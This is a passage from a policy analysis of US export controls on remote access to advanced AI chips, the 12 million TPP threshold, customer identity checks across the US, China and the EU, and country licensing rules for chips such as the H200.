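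Anthropic had released the newest version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, with improvements in cybersecurity and biology, and limited it to verified organisations. ENISA was not among them. According to a person who spoke to Bloomberg, the British institute that had tested the original was not either.

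## Export controls on compute rented from data centres abroad

A Chinese company that American developers refuse to serve can still train its own model or run an open one, if it can find the computing power. Since October 2023, US rules have barred unlicensed exports of the most advanced chips to third countries "for" companies with headquarters in China. But until November 2026 those companies appeared to be free to rent time on the same chips. The National Law Review recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, as data centres went up there to supply computing power to China. (Some of the chips were probably also diverted into China itself.)

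BIS's advice seemed to allow Chinese companies to use advanced AI chips in data centres abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. This is reasonable for cloud computing in general, where the customer gets the result of a calculation and the machine stays where it is. For AI chips, it meant that a company in Shenzhen could apparently use 10,000 H100s in Malaysia without a licence, though it needed one to import a single H100.

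The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes comments until 19 January 2027. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The law firm WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

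### Who needs a licence under section 744.24

The rule adds an end-use control to the export regulations as section 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to send covered items to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for the benefit of certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the 22 countries in Country Group D:5. The control therefore covers both Alibaba and its subsidiary in Singapore.

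The control covers advanced data-centre chips, the servers and other equipment that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover memory chips sold separately. A supplier who knows of the restricted use cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with little US content, so building American chips into a foreign server does not avoid the control. No licence exceptions apply.

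If a data centre will not explain how it checks its customers and the supplier cannot resolve the problem, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the restricted use.

The control continues to apply after delivery. If an operator with no covered customers later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to such customers, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence even if the chips do not move. WilmerHale notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in importing them, and that data centres run by US companies are not exempt. For example, an American cloud provider in Frankfurt would need a licence to start renting 1,000 H100s to Alibaba. According to the National Law Review (2026), a supplier that ships covered items without a licence must warn the buyer about later changes of use.

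BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which are sites connected physically or digitally that share resources and workloads as a single whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two linked buildings.

It is unclear whether an operator should add up the use of all its covered customers or count each customer separately. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that covered companies receive, which suggests adding them together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) instead refers to compute provided to "a Restricted Country-headquartered company". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from one data centre, its operator exceeds the threshold on the first reading but is far below it on the second. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses both the singular and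 the plural in its summary. A cautious operator will add up the use of all its covered customers.

On either reading, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, and no operator would exceed the threshold. If the company connected the sites with its own software, they might count as linked, but the operators might not know about the connection. The company could easily run a separate copy of a chatbot at each site, but training one model across ten distant sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

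The words "or for" cover intermediaries, such as the Singaporean developer with a client in Shanghai, and the preamble also covers customers that provide models to a Chinese company. It is unclear how broadly this applies. A Singaporean company might rent 5,000 H100s and sell API access to a hundred clients, one of them Chinese. If API access counts as providing a model, the operator still has to work out whether to count all 5,000 chips or only the Chinese client's share, perhaps 50.

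BIS will review licence applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting them, but notes that the rule does not specify the factors BIS will consider. So a Chinese carmaker that wants 2,000 H100s to simulate crashes cannot tell whether it has a better chance than a developer that wants them for a language model.

### The exception for recommender systems

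A supplier does not need a licence under section 744.24 if the data centre provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops use such systems to suggest products, and social-media companies use them to choose which videos to show. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users, so a system that also generates new content does not qualify. The exemption would presumably not cover a shopping site whose language model picks products and writes a description of each one.

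BIS says that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other advanced AI. That is probably true for cyberattacks and weapons design, but the preamble also lists weaponised disinformation among the dangers, and a system that selects what hundreds of millions of people see is relevant to that danger. BIS may also have had commercial reasons for the exception, since the rule would otherwise have disrupted large Chinese shopping and video platforms that serve customers outside China.

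The exception will also be hard to enforce. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night, and a report filed with BIS will not show the difference, so somebody would have to monitor what runs on them.

### The deadline for existing providers

A data centre that provided significant compute to covered companies before the rule came out must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or stop providing it. If it does neither, it will "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, although WilmerHale thinks BIS means the 12 million threshold.

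The operator must obtain the licence by the deadline, not just apply for it, so an operator that applies in December could still be waiting in February through no fault of its own. Legal 500 lists this among the questions the rule leaves open. The comment period closes only four weeks before the deadline, which gives BIS little time to fix the problem.

Some operators will find it easier to rent less compute to Chinese customers. An operator with 3,000 H100s in use by Chinese customers could cut that to 757 and drop below the threshold. Chinese companies would then have to find the other 2,243 elsewhere, possibly from operators that have no Chinese customers yet.

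### What 12 million TPP can train and run

The National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit, roughly | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a small installation by industry standards. The H100s would fit into 95 servers. The 2025 diffusion rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP, every year without a licence.

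The estimates that follow are simple arithmetic from the definition of TPP, and BIS has not published or endorsed them. Dividing the threshold by 16 gives the peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they sustain 40% of their peak speed, which is an assumption, the group performs about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Then:

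10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 386 days

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years on either 758 H100s or 334 B200s. The result is the same for both because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the threshold in total processing performance (TPP).

The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated for a Chinese developer used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company would need roughly 5,800 H100s to complete a run of that size in 100 days, and about 29,000 to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

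Fine-tuning takes far less. Training Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, with its 95 billion active parameters, on another 10 billion tokens would take

6 × (95 × 10^9) × 10^10 ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP

At 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, that is a little over five hours. A model of this design might run less efficiently, but even at a fifth of the speed the job would take about a day. (Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores, can take much more.)

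Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, or 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token for this one. Memory often limits how fast chips generate text, but even at 5% of their peak performance, these chips would produce about 200,000 tokens per second, enough for 17 million answers of 1,000 tokens every day. That is plenty for a large company's internal use, but not for a chatbot that serves all of China.

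The threshold therefore restricts large training runs and mass-market services much more than it restricts the adaptation of existing models. Some of the uses that BIS warns about, such as cyber-espionage, might require only a good open model and a modest number of chips. A much lower threshold would cover more of those uses, but operators would have to investigate many small customers.

Another weakness is that the threshold is based on how many chips a customer can use, not how long the customer can use them. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day exceeds it, but one that rents 700 for three years does not, although it gets more than 700 times as much computation.

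### The older control and its 50% test

Since 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) of the US export regulations has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In the preamble to the remote-access rule, as quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS says this phrase covers exports on such a company's behalf as well as deliveries to it. One example is a Chinese company that buys chips, directly or indirectly, for another party's data centre. Another is one that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total compute.

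This older control depends on a customer's share of the data centre, while the new one in section 744.24 depends on how much compute the customer can access, so one can apply without the other. If a Chinese company uses 250 of a data centre's 400 H100s, it is the primary user but has access to only about 4 million TPP, so only the older control applies. If it uses 10,000 of the 100,000 H100s on a campus, it has only a tenth of the compute but more than 150 million TPP, so only the new control applies. The recommender exception belongs to section 744.24, so it may not exempt a Chinese video platform that uses most of a data centre from the older control.

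BIS also maintains that the older control "is not, and has never been" limited to deliveries to Chinese companies, and that companies that have violated it should voluntarily disclose this. On this view, a supplier may have broken the law in 2024 by selling chips to a Malaysian data centre that it knew was being built mainly for a Chinese tenant. The National Law Review describes this as making the prohibition retroactive. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable".

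BIS has an argument from the text, because "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity". It would be odd if a Chinese company could avoid the control by buying the chips and having them delivered to a cooperative data centre operator. A data centre built to serve one Chinese tenant is a similar case, because the tenant gets nearly everything it would have wanted the hardware for, even though it never owns it.

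The 2023 rule did not expressly say that "for an entity" covered rented compute, and the phrase contains no percentage. A supplier that read the rule alongside BIS's advice on computing services could reasonably have concluded that rentals were lawful. BIS's reading is more convincing when applied to a Chinese buyer than to a Chinese renter, and the 50% figure looks like a new rule that BIS is presenting as an old one.

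*BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes an earlier clarification in which BIS explained that the licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters predated the diffusion rule, so its decision not to enforce that rule did not suspend the requirement. This supports BIS's claim that the older control was in force all along, though not its reading of "for an entity". But BIS also told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they had if their activities otherwise complied with the regulations, which operators may well have taken as reassurance.

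A company that discloses its past sales to BIS may get more lenient treatment, but it also gives BIS evidence about sales that the company may have rightly considered lawful. If it stays silent and a court later agrees with BIS, it will be worse off than if it had disclosed them.

### Compute rented inside the United States

A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia falls outside section 744.24, because those chips have never left the United States. BIS's summary refers to data centres "wherever located", but elsewhere the preamble refers to data centres outside the United States, and the note on customer checks refers to the "foreign data center".

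An American cloud company would need a licence to rent 20,000 H100s to a Chinese developer from its site in Singapore, but this section would not require one for the same rental from its site in Virginia. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months. The developer could then download the weights, because the remote-access rule repealed the only licence requirement written for such weights.

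Compute in the United States is less worrying partly because American authorities can demand records from a data centre in Virginia and order it to cut off a customer, which is much harder in Malaysia. Cloud companies may also turn such customers away for their own reasons. But the authorities could stop a training run only if they learned about it before it ended. If the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training frontier models on American chips, excluding American data centres is hard to justify as policy. The exclusion makes more sense as a limit on what an export-control agency may regulate.

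### The dispute over BIS's authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control the export, re-export and transfer of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale argues that the remote-access rule appears to go further, because it regulates a service that companies outside the United States provide with chips they already have. The firm says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

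BIS probably has a stronger case for some parts of the new control than for others. Its case is fairly strong when a supplier is about to ship chips. End-use controls have long required licences because of what a buyer plans to do with an item, and that can include renting it to a Chinese company. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of its existing ones, which seems fair for new shipments.

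The rule is harder to defend when it applies to an operator that received its chips lawfully and later accepts a Chinese tenant. BIS says the change of use is a transfer. But the operator keeps the chips and gives the tenant only computational capacity, which BIS used to describe as outside the regulations.

The 90-day deadline has the weakest legal basis, since an operator that continues to serve an existing customer has not shipped anything or changed how it uses its chips. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify the prohibition these licences would provide relief from. The threat of "future export restrictions" suggests that BIS may be relying on its control over the next shipment to the operator. That could work well in practice, because a data centre that cannot buy new American chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

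The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle the matter for the future by extending the 2018 statute so that BIS could restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to controlled technology, including AI chips, through cloud services. The bill has some bipartisan support but had not become law when the rule came out. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

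The bill was only weak evidence against the June directive on Anthropic's models. It is stronger evidence against BIS's authority over rented compute, because BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed the new authority, and had advised companies that its rules did not cover computing services. Passing the bill might even weaken BIS's claim that it already had this power, since a company accused of a violation in 2024 could ask why Congress had to add it.

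A court may not decide any of this soon. The companies with the most reason to sue also depend on BIS for licences, and a foreign operator that won its case would still need to buy chips from suppliers that BIS regulates. A test case is more likely to come from a company that BIS tries to penalise for past rentals, because that company would have less to lose.

### Responses since publication

Much of the early response has come from law firms that advise chip suppliers and data-centre operators. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for industry to raise in comments. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This could keep their sites from counting as linked, but would lose some of the efficiency that makes large cloud networks cheap.

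Beijing and the governments of the countries that host these data centres seem to have said little publicly so far. The host governments have reason to be careful. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export-control system. The department could also blacklist the companies involved. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which built up much of this business, already need licences for most advanced chips, so losing Washington's goodwill could hurt them more than losing some Chinese tenants.

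Chinese companies can ask the data centre operators they rent from to apply for licences, spread their rentals over more operators, or move some of the work to the United States. Their choice will depend largely on how BIS decides the first applications and whether it grants any before 17 February.

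## Identity checks on cloud and model customers

Some data-centre operators must keep their Chinese customers below a limit, and some developers refuse to serve companies under Chinese control. Both rely on know-your-customer checks, a practice from banking, to identify these customers. China requires cloud companies to verify their users. The United States mainly requires chip sellers to ask how foreign data centres check their customers, and EU law contains no comparable duty.

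### What a check can establish

Tamarind Labs, a fictional company with 30 employees in Singapore, wants to rent 2,000 H100s. A holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns all of Tamarind's shares, and a carmaker in Shenzhen owns the holding company. Tamarind doesn't tell anyone about the carmaker.

Tamarind's legal identity is the easiest thing to verify. An extract from Singapore's company register shows that the company exists, and the passport of the director who signs the contract shows that the signatory is a real person, but neither document shows who gives the director instructions.

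The register names the holding company as the shareholder, but the public probably can't trace ownership further, because the British Virgin Islands does not open its shareholder records to everyone. A cloud provider can ask Tamarind for an ownership chart with supporting documents, and refuse service without them. To get service while hiding its owners, Tamarind would have to lie in writing, which is riskier than saying nothing.

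Internet addresses and billing details give a customer's approximate location, although a customer can disguise its internet address. Tamarind's engineers do work in Singapore, so in this case the location is accurate but still misleading.

Purpose is the hardest to check. Tamarind can say that it is developing warehouse software and then train a language model for the carmaker. The provider can see how many chips Tamarind uses and for how long, but it usually has to rely on Tamarind to say what the work is for.

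The company that contracts with the customer normally checks the customer's identity. This may be a cloud provider, a reseller or the developer of a hosted model. Everyone further up the chain, including the chip manufacturer, depends on what that company found and is willing to pass on.

### Executive Order 13984 and the 2024 proposal

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented servers and storage on which customers run their own software) to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers for espionage or theft and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were.

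Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 but did not publish a full proposal until January 2024. By then President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had added AI to the task. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) sets out the combined scheme:

- US providers would verify the identity of foreign customers who opened or kept an account, and would require their foreign resellers to do the same.
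- They would report to Commerce when they knew that a transaction could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers would send such reports up through the US provider.
- Commerce could prohibit or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers from a country with many offenders, after an investigation.
- A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good enough programme against abuse.

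Biden's order provisionally set the threshold for a large model at 10^26 operations, so the reports would have covered only the very largest training runs. The identity checks would have applied to much smaller customers, because a hacker may need only one cheap server.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in a copy collected in March 2025, lists the proposal as not yet enacted, and no final rule seems to have followed. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the direct instruction to require reports on AI training. Executive Order 13984 apparently remains in force, so Commerce could still finish the part on customer identity.

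If Tamarind rents its 2,000 chips in Virginia today, no general US rule requires the provider to find out about the carmaker. The provider must avoid customers under US sanctions and will probably check Tamarind's name against the official sanctions lists, but neither Tamarind nor its parent is on them. The remote-access rule does not apply either, because the chips are in the United States.

### Note 3 of the remote-access rule

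Tamarind might instead rent from an operator in Frankfurt that is buying new chips from an American supplier. Its 2,000 H100s total about 32 million aggregate TPP, above the rule's threshold of 12 million. The supplier therefore needs a licence if it knows who owns Tamarind, and Note 3 to section 744.24 sets out what it must do to show that it does not know.

Under the *Know your customer guidance* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters ordinarily need not "go behind" what a customer tells them unless there are red flags or the regulations expressly require it. Under the stricter Note 3, as quoted by the National Law Review, BIS expects the supplier to obtain "sufficient information" about the data centre's own customer checks and to be able to produce it. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. If the data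 centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS treats that as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must resolve the red flag before shipping.

In practice the Frankfurt operator would ask Tamarind for its ownership chart, and the supplier would ask the operator how it had checked the chart. If Tamarind refused, the operator would have to explain the gap in its records. Although Note 3 punishes a failure to ask, the supplier probably would not have "knowledge" and could ship without a licence if Tamarind supplied a convincing forgery and the operator checked it reasonably carefully.

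How much the operator must disclose is uncertain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) refers to information about the data centre's screening practices and procedures, which might not include customers' names. A supplier that has to satisfy BIS may also want the screening results. Operators have good reason to resist because a customer list is commercially valuable and some suppliers also sell to the operators' competitors. An operator could perhaps certify that no customer has owners in the listed countries and let an outside auditor inspect the evidence.

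The checks also seem to collect more information than is needed to apply the licence requirement. Suppose the carmaker owned 30% of Tamarind and a Singaporean family owned the rest. The operator would have to report the Chinese stake, but Tamarind would arguably not have a Chinese ultimate parent, so its computing power might not count towards the threshold. Jones Day read the restriction more broadly, as covering companies that persons in D:5 countries own or control. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions ownership when it describes the checks, but it defines the restricted companies by where they or their ultimate parents are headquartered.

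The operator also has to look beyond its own customers, because the rule extends to customers that do AI work for Chinese companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators may have to amend their contracts to get information about such work. Katten recommends that operators obtain statements about intended use, prohibit resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit customers and cut off their access. Under such terms, Tamarind would have to state in writing that it was not working for a Chinese company, and the operator could terminate the contract if it learned otherwise.

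These checks apply to fairly small sites. BIS guidance for exporters in May 2025 had focused on data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review. Exceeding 12 million TPP takes 95 H100 servers, which together draw only about 1 megawatt, at roughly 10 kilowatts each.

### Real-name registration in China

China has the broadest identity rules of the three. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing internet access, domain names, telephone service, instant messaging or the means to publish information. The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, expressly adds cloud services and server hosting. A provider must turn away anyone who refuses to give a real identity, even if the person wants very little computing power.

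For individuals, the check often starts with a mobile number, which the telephone company has already linked to an identity document. Companies can use their unified social credit code, the number under which the state registers them. Users may still go by a pseudonym in public, but the provider knows their identity and the authorities can ask the provider for it.

China's April 2023 draft measures on generative AI would have expressly required providers to obtain users' real identities, but the final version left this out. However, since January 2023, separate rules have required providers of "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter text, images, sound or video, to verify users and have barred them from offering publishing functions to unverified users. A chatbot that anyone in China can use will therefore usually require a telephone number.

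If Tamarind rented servers in Shanghai, the cloud provider would record its Singapore registration and its representative's identity. The real-name rules would not require the provider to trace Tamarind's ownership to Shenzhen. A Chinese provider would have little reason to worry about Chinese ownership, but the same check would also miss a hidden American parent. The rules are designed to identify the person behind a fraud or an illegal post, so they provide little information about which foreign company benefits from a large training run.

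### The absence of an EU duty

EU law imposes no general duty on cloud companies or model providers to verify who their customers are. The AI Act requires model providers to give information to companies that build on their models, but not to check those companies' identities or owners. The Code of Practice mentions limiting API access to vetted users, but only as one possible safeguard for a risky model.

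EU law requires identity checks in other sectors, but none of these duties covers renting computing power in general. Banks must identify their customers under anti-money-laundering law, online marketplaces must collect traders' details under the Digital Services Act, and domain-name registries must verify registration data under the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity. Since August 2026, authorities in one member state have been able to order many online service providers in another to hand over subscriber data that the providers already hold. EU sanctions give cloud companies a reason to screen for listed persons, but this screening would not identify Tamarind's parent.

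The operator in Frankfurt therefore has no EU duty to discover the carmaker. It may investigate Tamarind only because its American supplier asks it to. EU data-protection law limits how it does so. The law covers the names and passports of individual owners, though mostly not information about companies. A US rule does not count as a "legal obligation" that justifies processing the owners' data, because the obligation must come from EU or member-state law. The operator would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests, collect only what it needed, and find a lawful way to send any personal data to the United States.

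### Proposals for checks by compute providers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that the US government should require compute providers to identify customers whose computing use exceeds a threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases. The government would adjust the threshold as technology changed, so that the checks would not apply to ordinary cloud customers.

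Egan and Heim argued that controlling rented compute can be more precise than banning chip sales, because a government can allow a customer a certain amount of computing power and suspend access later. This is a good argument where the provider cooperates and the government has power over it. It is weaker if customers can move to a country without similar controls, which is why Egan and Heim also wanted international agreement.

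*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes four possible roles for compute providers: securing models and infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and in some cases enforcing rules by refusing service. It also argues that providers can learn how much computation a customer uses, and for what general type of work, without reading the customer's code or data.

The amount is simple to bound:

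maximum FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds

If Tamarind uses its 2,000 H100s for 90 days, the limit for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is

2,000 × (9.895 × 10^14) × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

At 40% of peak speed, it would actually perform about 6 × 10^24. The provider can work this out from the bill, and can be confident that this rental alone did not produce a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. (Eight-bit arithmetic would double both figures.)

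The type of work is harder to infer. Chips that train a large model together exchange data steadily for weeks, while a chatbot's workload rises and falls with its users. A provider can often see the difference in network traffic and power use. But some work mixes the two, and a customer that knew what the provider was looking for might disguise its pattern. None of these measurements would reveal the carmaker, so they can supplement a check on ownership but not replace it.

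### Checks by model developers

Developers of hosted models have begun to verify customers for their own reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a person's government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models by API. In February 2026 it added Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which people who do defensive security work can verify their identity and get fewer refusals. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved organisations.

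Identity checks make sense for capabilities with both good and bad uses. A hospital's security team and a criminal may ask a model the same question about the same software flaw, so the developer can't tell them apart by the question alone. Checking identity helps distinguish them and gives the developer somebody to hold responsible. Unlike most cloud companies, the developer can also monitor requests and withdraw access if they stop fitting the customer's stated purpose.

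Anthropic's terms would exclude Tamarind because a Chinese company indirectly owns all of it, but Tamarind's Singaporean administrator could still honestly pass an identity check. A passport would not show who owns the company, so a developer that wants to apply an ownership rule has to investigate ownership as well.

### Resellers, shell companies and split workloads

Every reseller between the provider and the user adds an identity check that somebody else has to trust. If Tamarind rented through a broker in Dubai, the Frankfurt operator might know only the broker. The 2024 proposal dealt with this by making US providers responsible for their resellers' checks. The remote-access rule has a similar effect, because a data centre may be unable to answer its supplier's questions if its reseller tells it little about the user. An operator can also refuse to rent large amounts of compute through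 anyone who will not name the final customer.

Shell companies are harder to deal with because their documents can be genuine and still leave out the person in control. A nominee may hold shares for somebody else, or a contract may give a company influence without any shares. The National Law Review reports that BIS included indirect ownership to prevent avoidance through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Covering indirect ownership helps when records of it exist, but a cloud company cannot compel a foreign registry or bank to produce them. It can look for inconsistencies, such as a yearly bill in the tens of millions of dollars for a company with 30 people and no products.

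A customer can also divide its work among providers, so that each sees only a modest rental. Even with better checks, no provider could add up what the others supply. A government that received reports from all of them could calculate the total if the reports identified the same ultimate owner. Such a register would help investigators, but anyone who broke into it could also see the plans of every large AI developer.

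Some commenters told Commerce that malicious actors are "savvy enough" to avoid any identity check. They may be right about hackers who need one server for an afternoon. A company that needs thousands of advanced chips for months leaves many more traces, because it has to sign a large contract, make large payments and deal with engineers at the data centre. Checks are likely to work considerably better against such a company, but even then they will mostly just make deception harder.

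### Cost and privacy

Cloud companies objected to the 2024 proposal partly because they would have had to build systems to identify very large numbers of customers. Providers had told Commerce that they collected no uniform set of data, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues compared the duties to those in finance, called them potentially burdensome, and noted that the definition of covered services was broad enough to include content delivery networks and domain name resolution.

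The burden depends heavily on the customer's size. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, Tamarind would pay about $35 million a year to rent 2,000 H100s, and a $20,000 investigation of its ownership would cost less than 0.1% of that. For a customer who pays $5 a month for a small server, even a $2 automated check would take more than 3% of the first year's revenue. Cost is thus a good argument against checking every customer, but not against checking those who buy large amounts of AI compute.

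Another objection was that foreign customers would switch to foreign providers. This is plausible for ordinary servers, which companies in many countries offer. It is less of a problem for advanced AI compute, because most foreign providers also need American chips, and their suppliers will ask them the questions in Note 3.

Loss of privacy is harder to measure in money. A database of passports attracts thieves, and people may avoid lawful but sensitive activity if they cannot do it anonymously. In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted on them. Hackers stole the data of about 35 million users from one internet company in 2011, and the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement a year later.

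Supporters of checks on compute can reply that a threshold would exempt nearly all individuals, and that a company renting thousands of chips has a weak claim to anonymity. That reply does not apply to hosted models, whose users include people asking about an illness or a dispute with their employer. A developer that links passports to such conversations holds far more intimate records than a data centre operator. It can reduce the harm by asking for identity only when someone wants a sensitive capability, storing the documents separately and deleting them after verification.

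## Where advanced chips may be installed and who may hold them

A supplier checks its customer before shipping, but a chip can remain in use for years afterwards and change location and owner several times. US export law therefore covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change who holds a chip or how they use it within a foreign country.

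According to the National Law Review, BIS kept its worldwide rule on foreign-made advanced chips when it repealed the diffusion rule. Chips inside foreign-made servers therefore remain under US control, and a data centre in São Paulo may need a US licence even to sell such a server to a local competitor.

BIS also claims some authority over Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere "risks violating" US export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A data centre that cannot get Nvidia chips therefore takes a legal risk if it buys Huawei's instead.

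### The licence for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. They already needed one for about 40 other countries, according to Legal 500. BIS says it added the five because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips might end up with someone the US has not authorised. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

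BIS reviews applications case by case. It considers US security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country coordinates enforcement with BIS. A Malaysian company's chances of approval therefore depend partly on what its government does.

The requirement does not apply if the consignee or end user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. The exporter must still report every such transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the destination, product, TPP, quantity and date. It does not identify customers who later rent time on the chips.

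Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian conglomerate run neighbouring data centres in Johor, and each orders 5,000 H200s. Neither has Chinese customers. The American company can take delivery as soon as Nvidia can ship, while the Malaysian one has to apply for a licence and may not get it. The conglomerate could avoid needing a licence by leasing its building to an American company that brings its own chips. It would then earn rent, but the American company would control the computing power.

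The conglomerate might also be able to own the chips and rent them to an American customer, since the exclusion covers a consignee "or" an end user with US headquarters. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, seems to expect something similar, saying in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* that buyers serving US companies may face simpler checks than those serving other customers. A cautious supplier would want BIS to confirm this reading of the exclusion first.

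The best argument for favouring American companies is that US courts can reach their assets and BIS can demand their records without a foreign government's help. But headquarters are a crude proxy for reliability. A new American start-up with little to lose qualifies for the exclusion, while a large Malaysian company whose whole business depends on future Nvidia deliveries does not. (American companies still need the separate licence for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese customers.)

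The United Arab Emirates gets better terms, which BIS set out in July 2026 and kept in November. Most transfers of advanced chips there need a licence, but BIS presumes approval. A supplier needs no licence if BIS has approved the consignee and every end user by name. Local companies in the Emirates can therefore receive chips without a licence, which only American companies can do in Malaysia. A&O Shearman reports that BIS also presumes approval for most other countries that already needed licences and are not under a US arms embargo, so Malaysian buyers are worse off on paper than buyers in much of the Middle East.

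The table shows the rules for an order of H200s, assuming that nobody triggers the control on rented compute.

| Recipient | Licence needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| US company in Malaysia | No, with monthly reports | None |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| Approved company in the Emirates, with approved end users | No | None |
| Other company in the Emirates | Yes | Presumption of approval |
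| Chinese company in China | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions below |

### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 by replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips already on sale in the United States. To qualify for this review, an exporter must meet several conditions:

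- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- An independent laboratory with US headquarters must test each shipment in the United States before export. It may test a representative sample.
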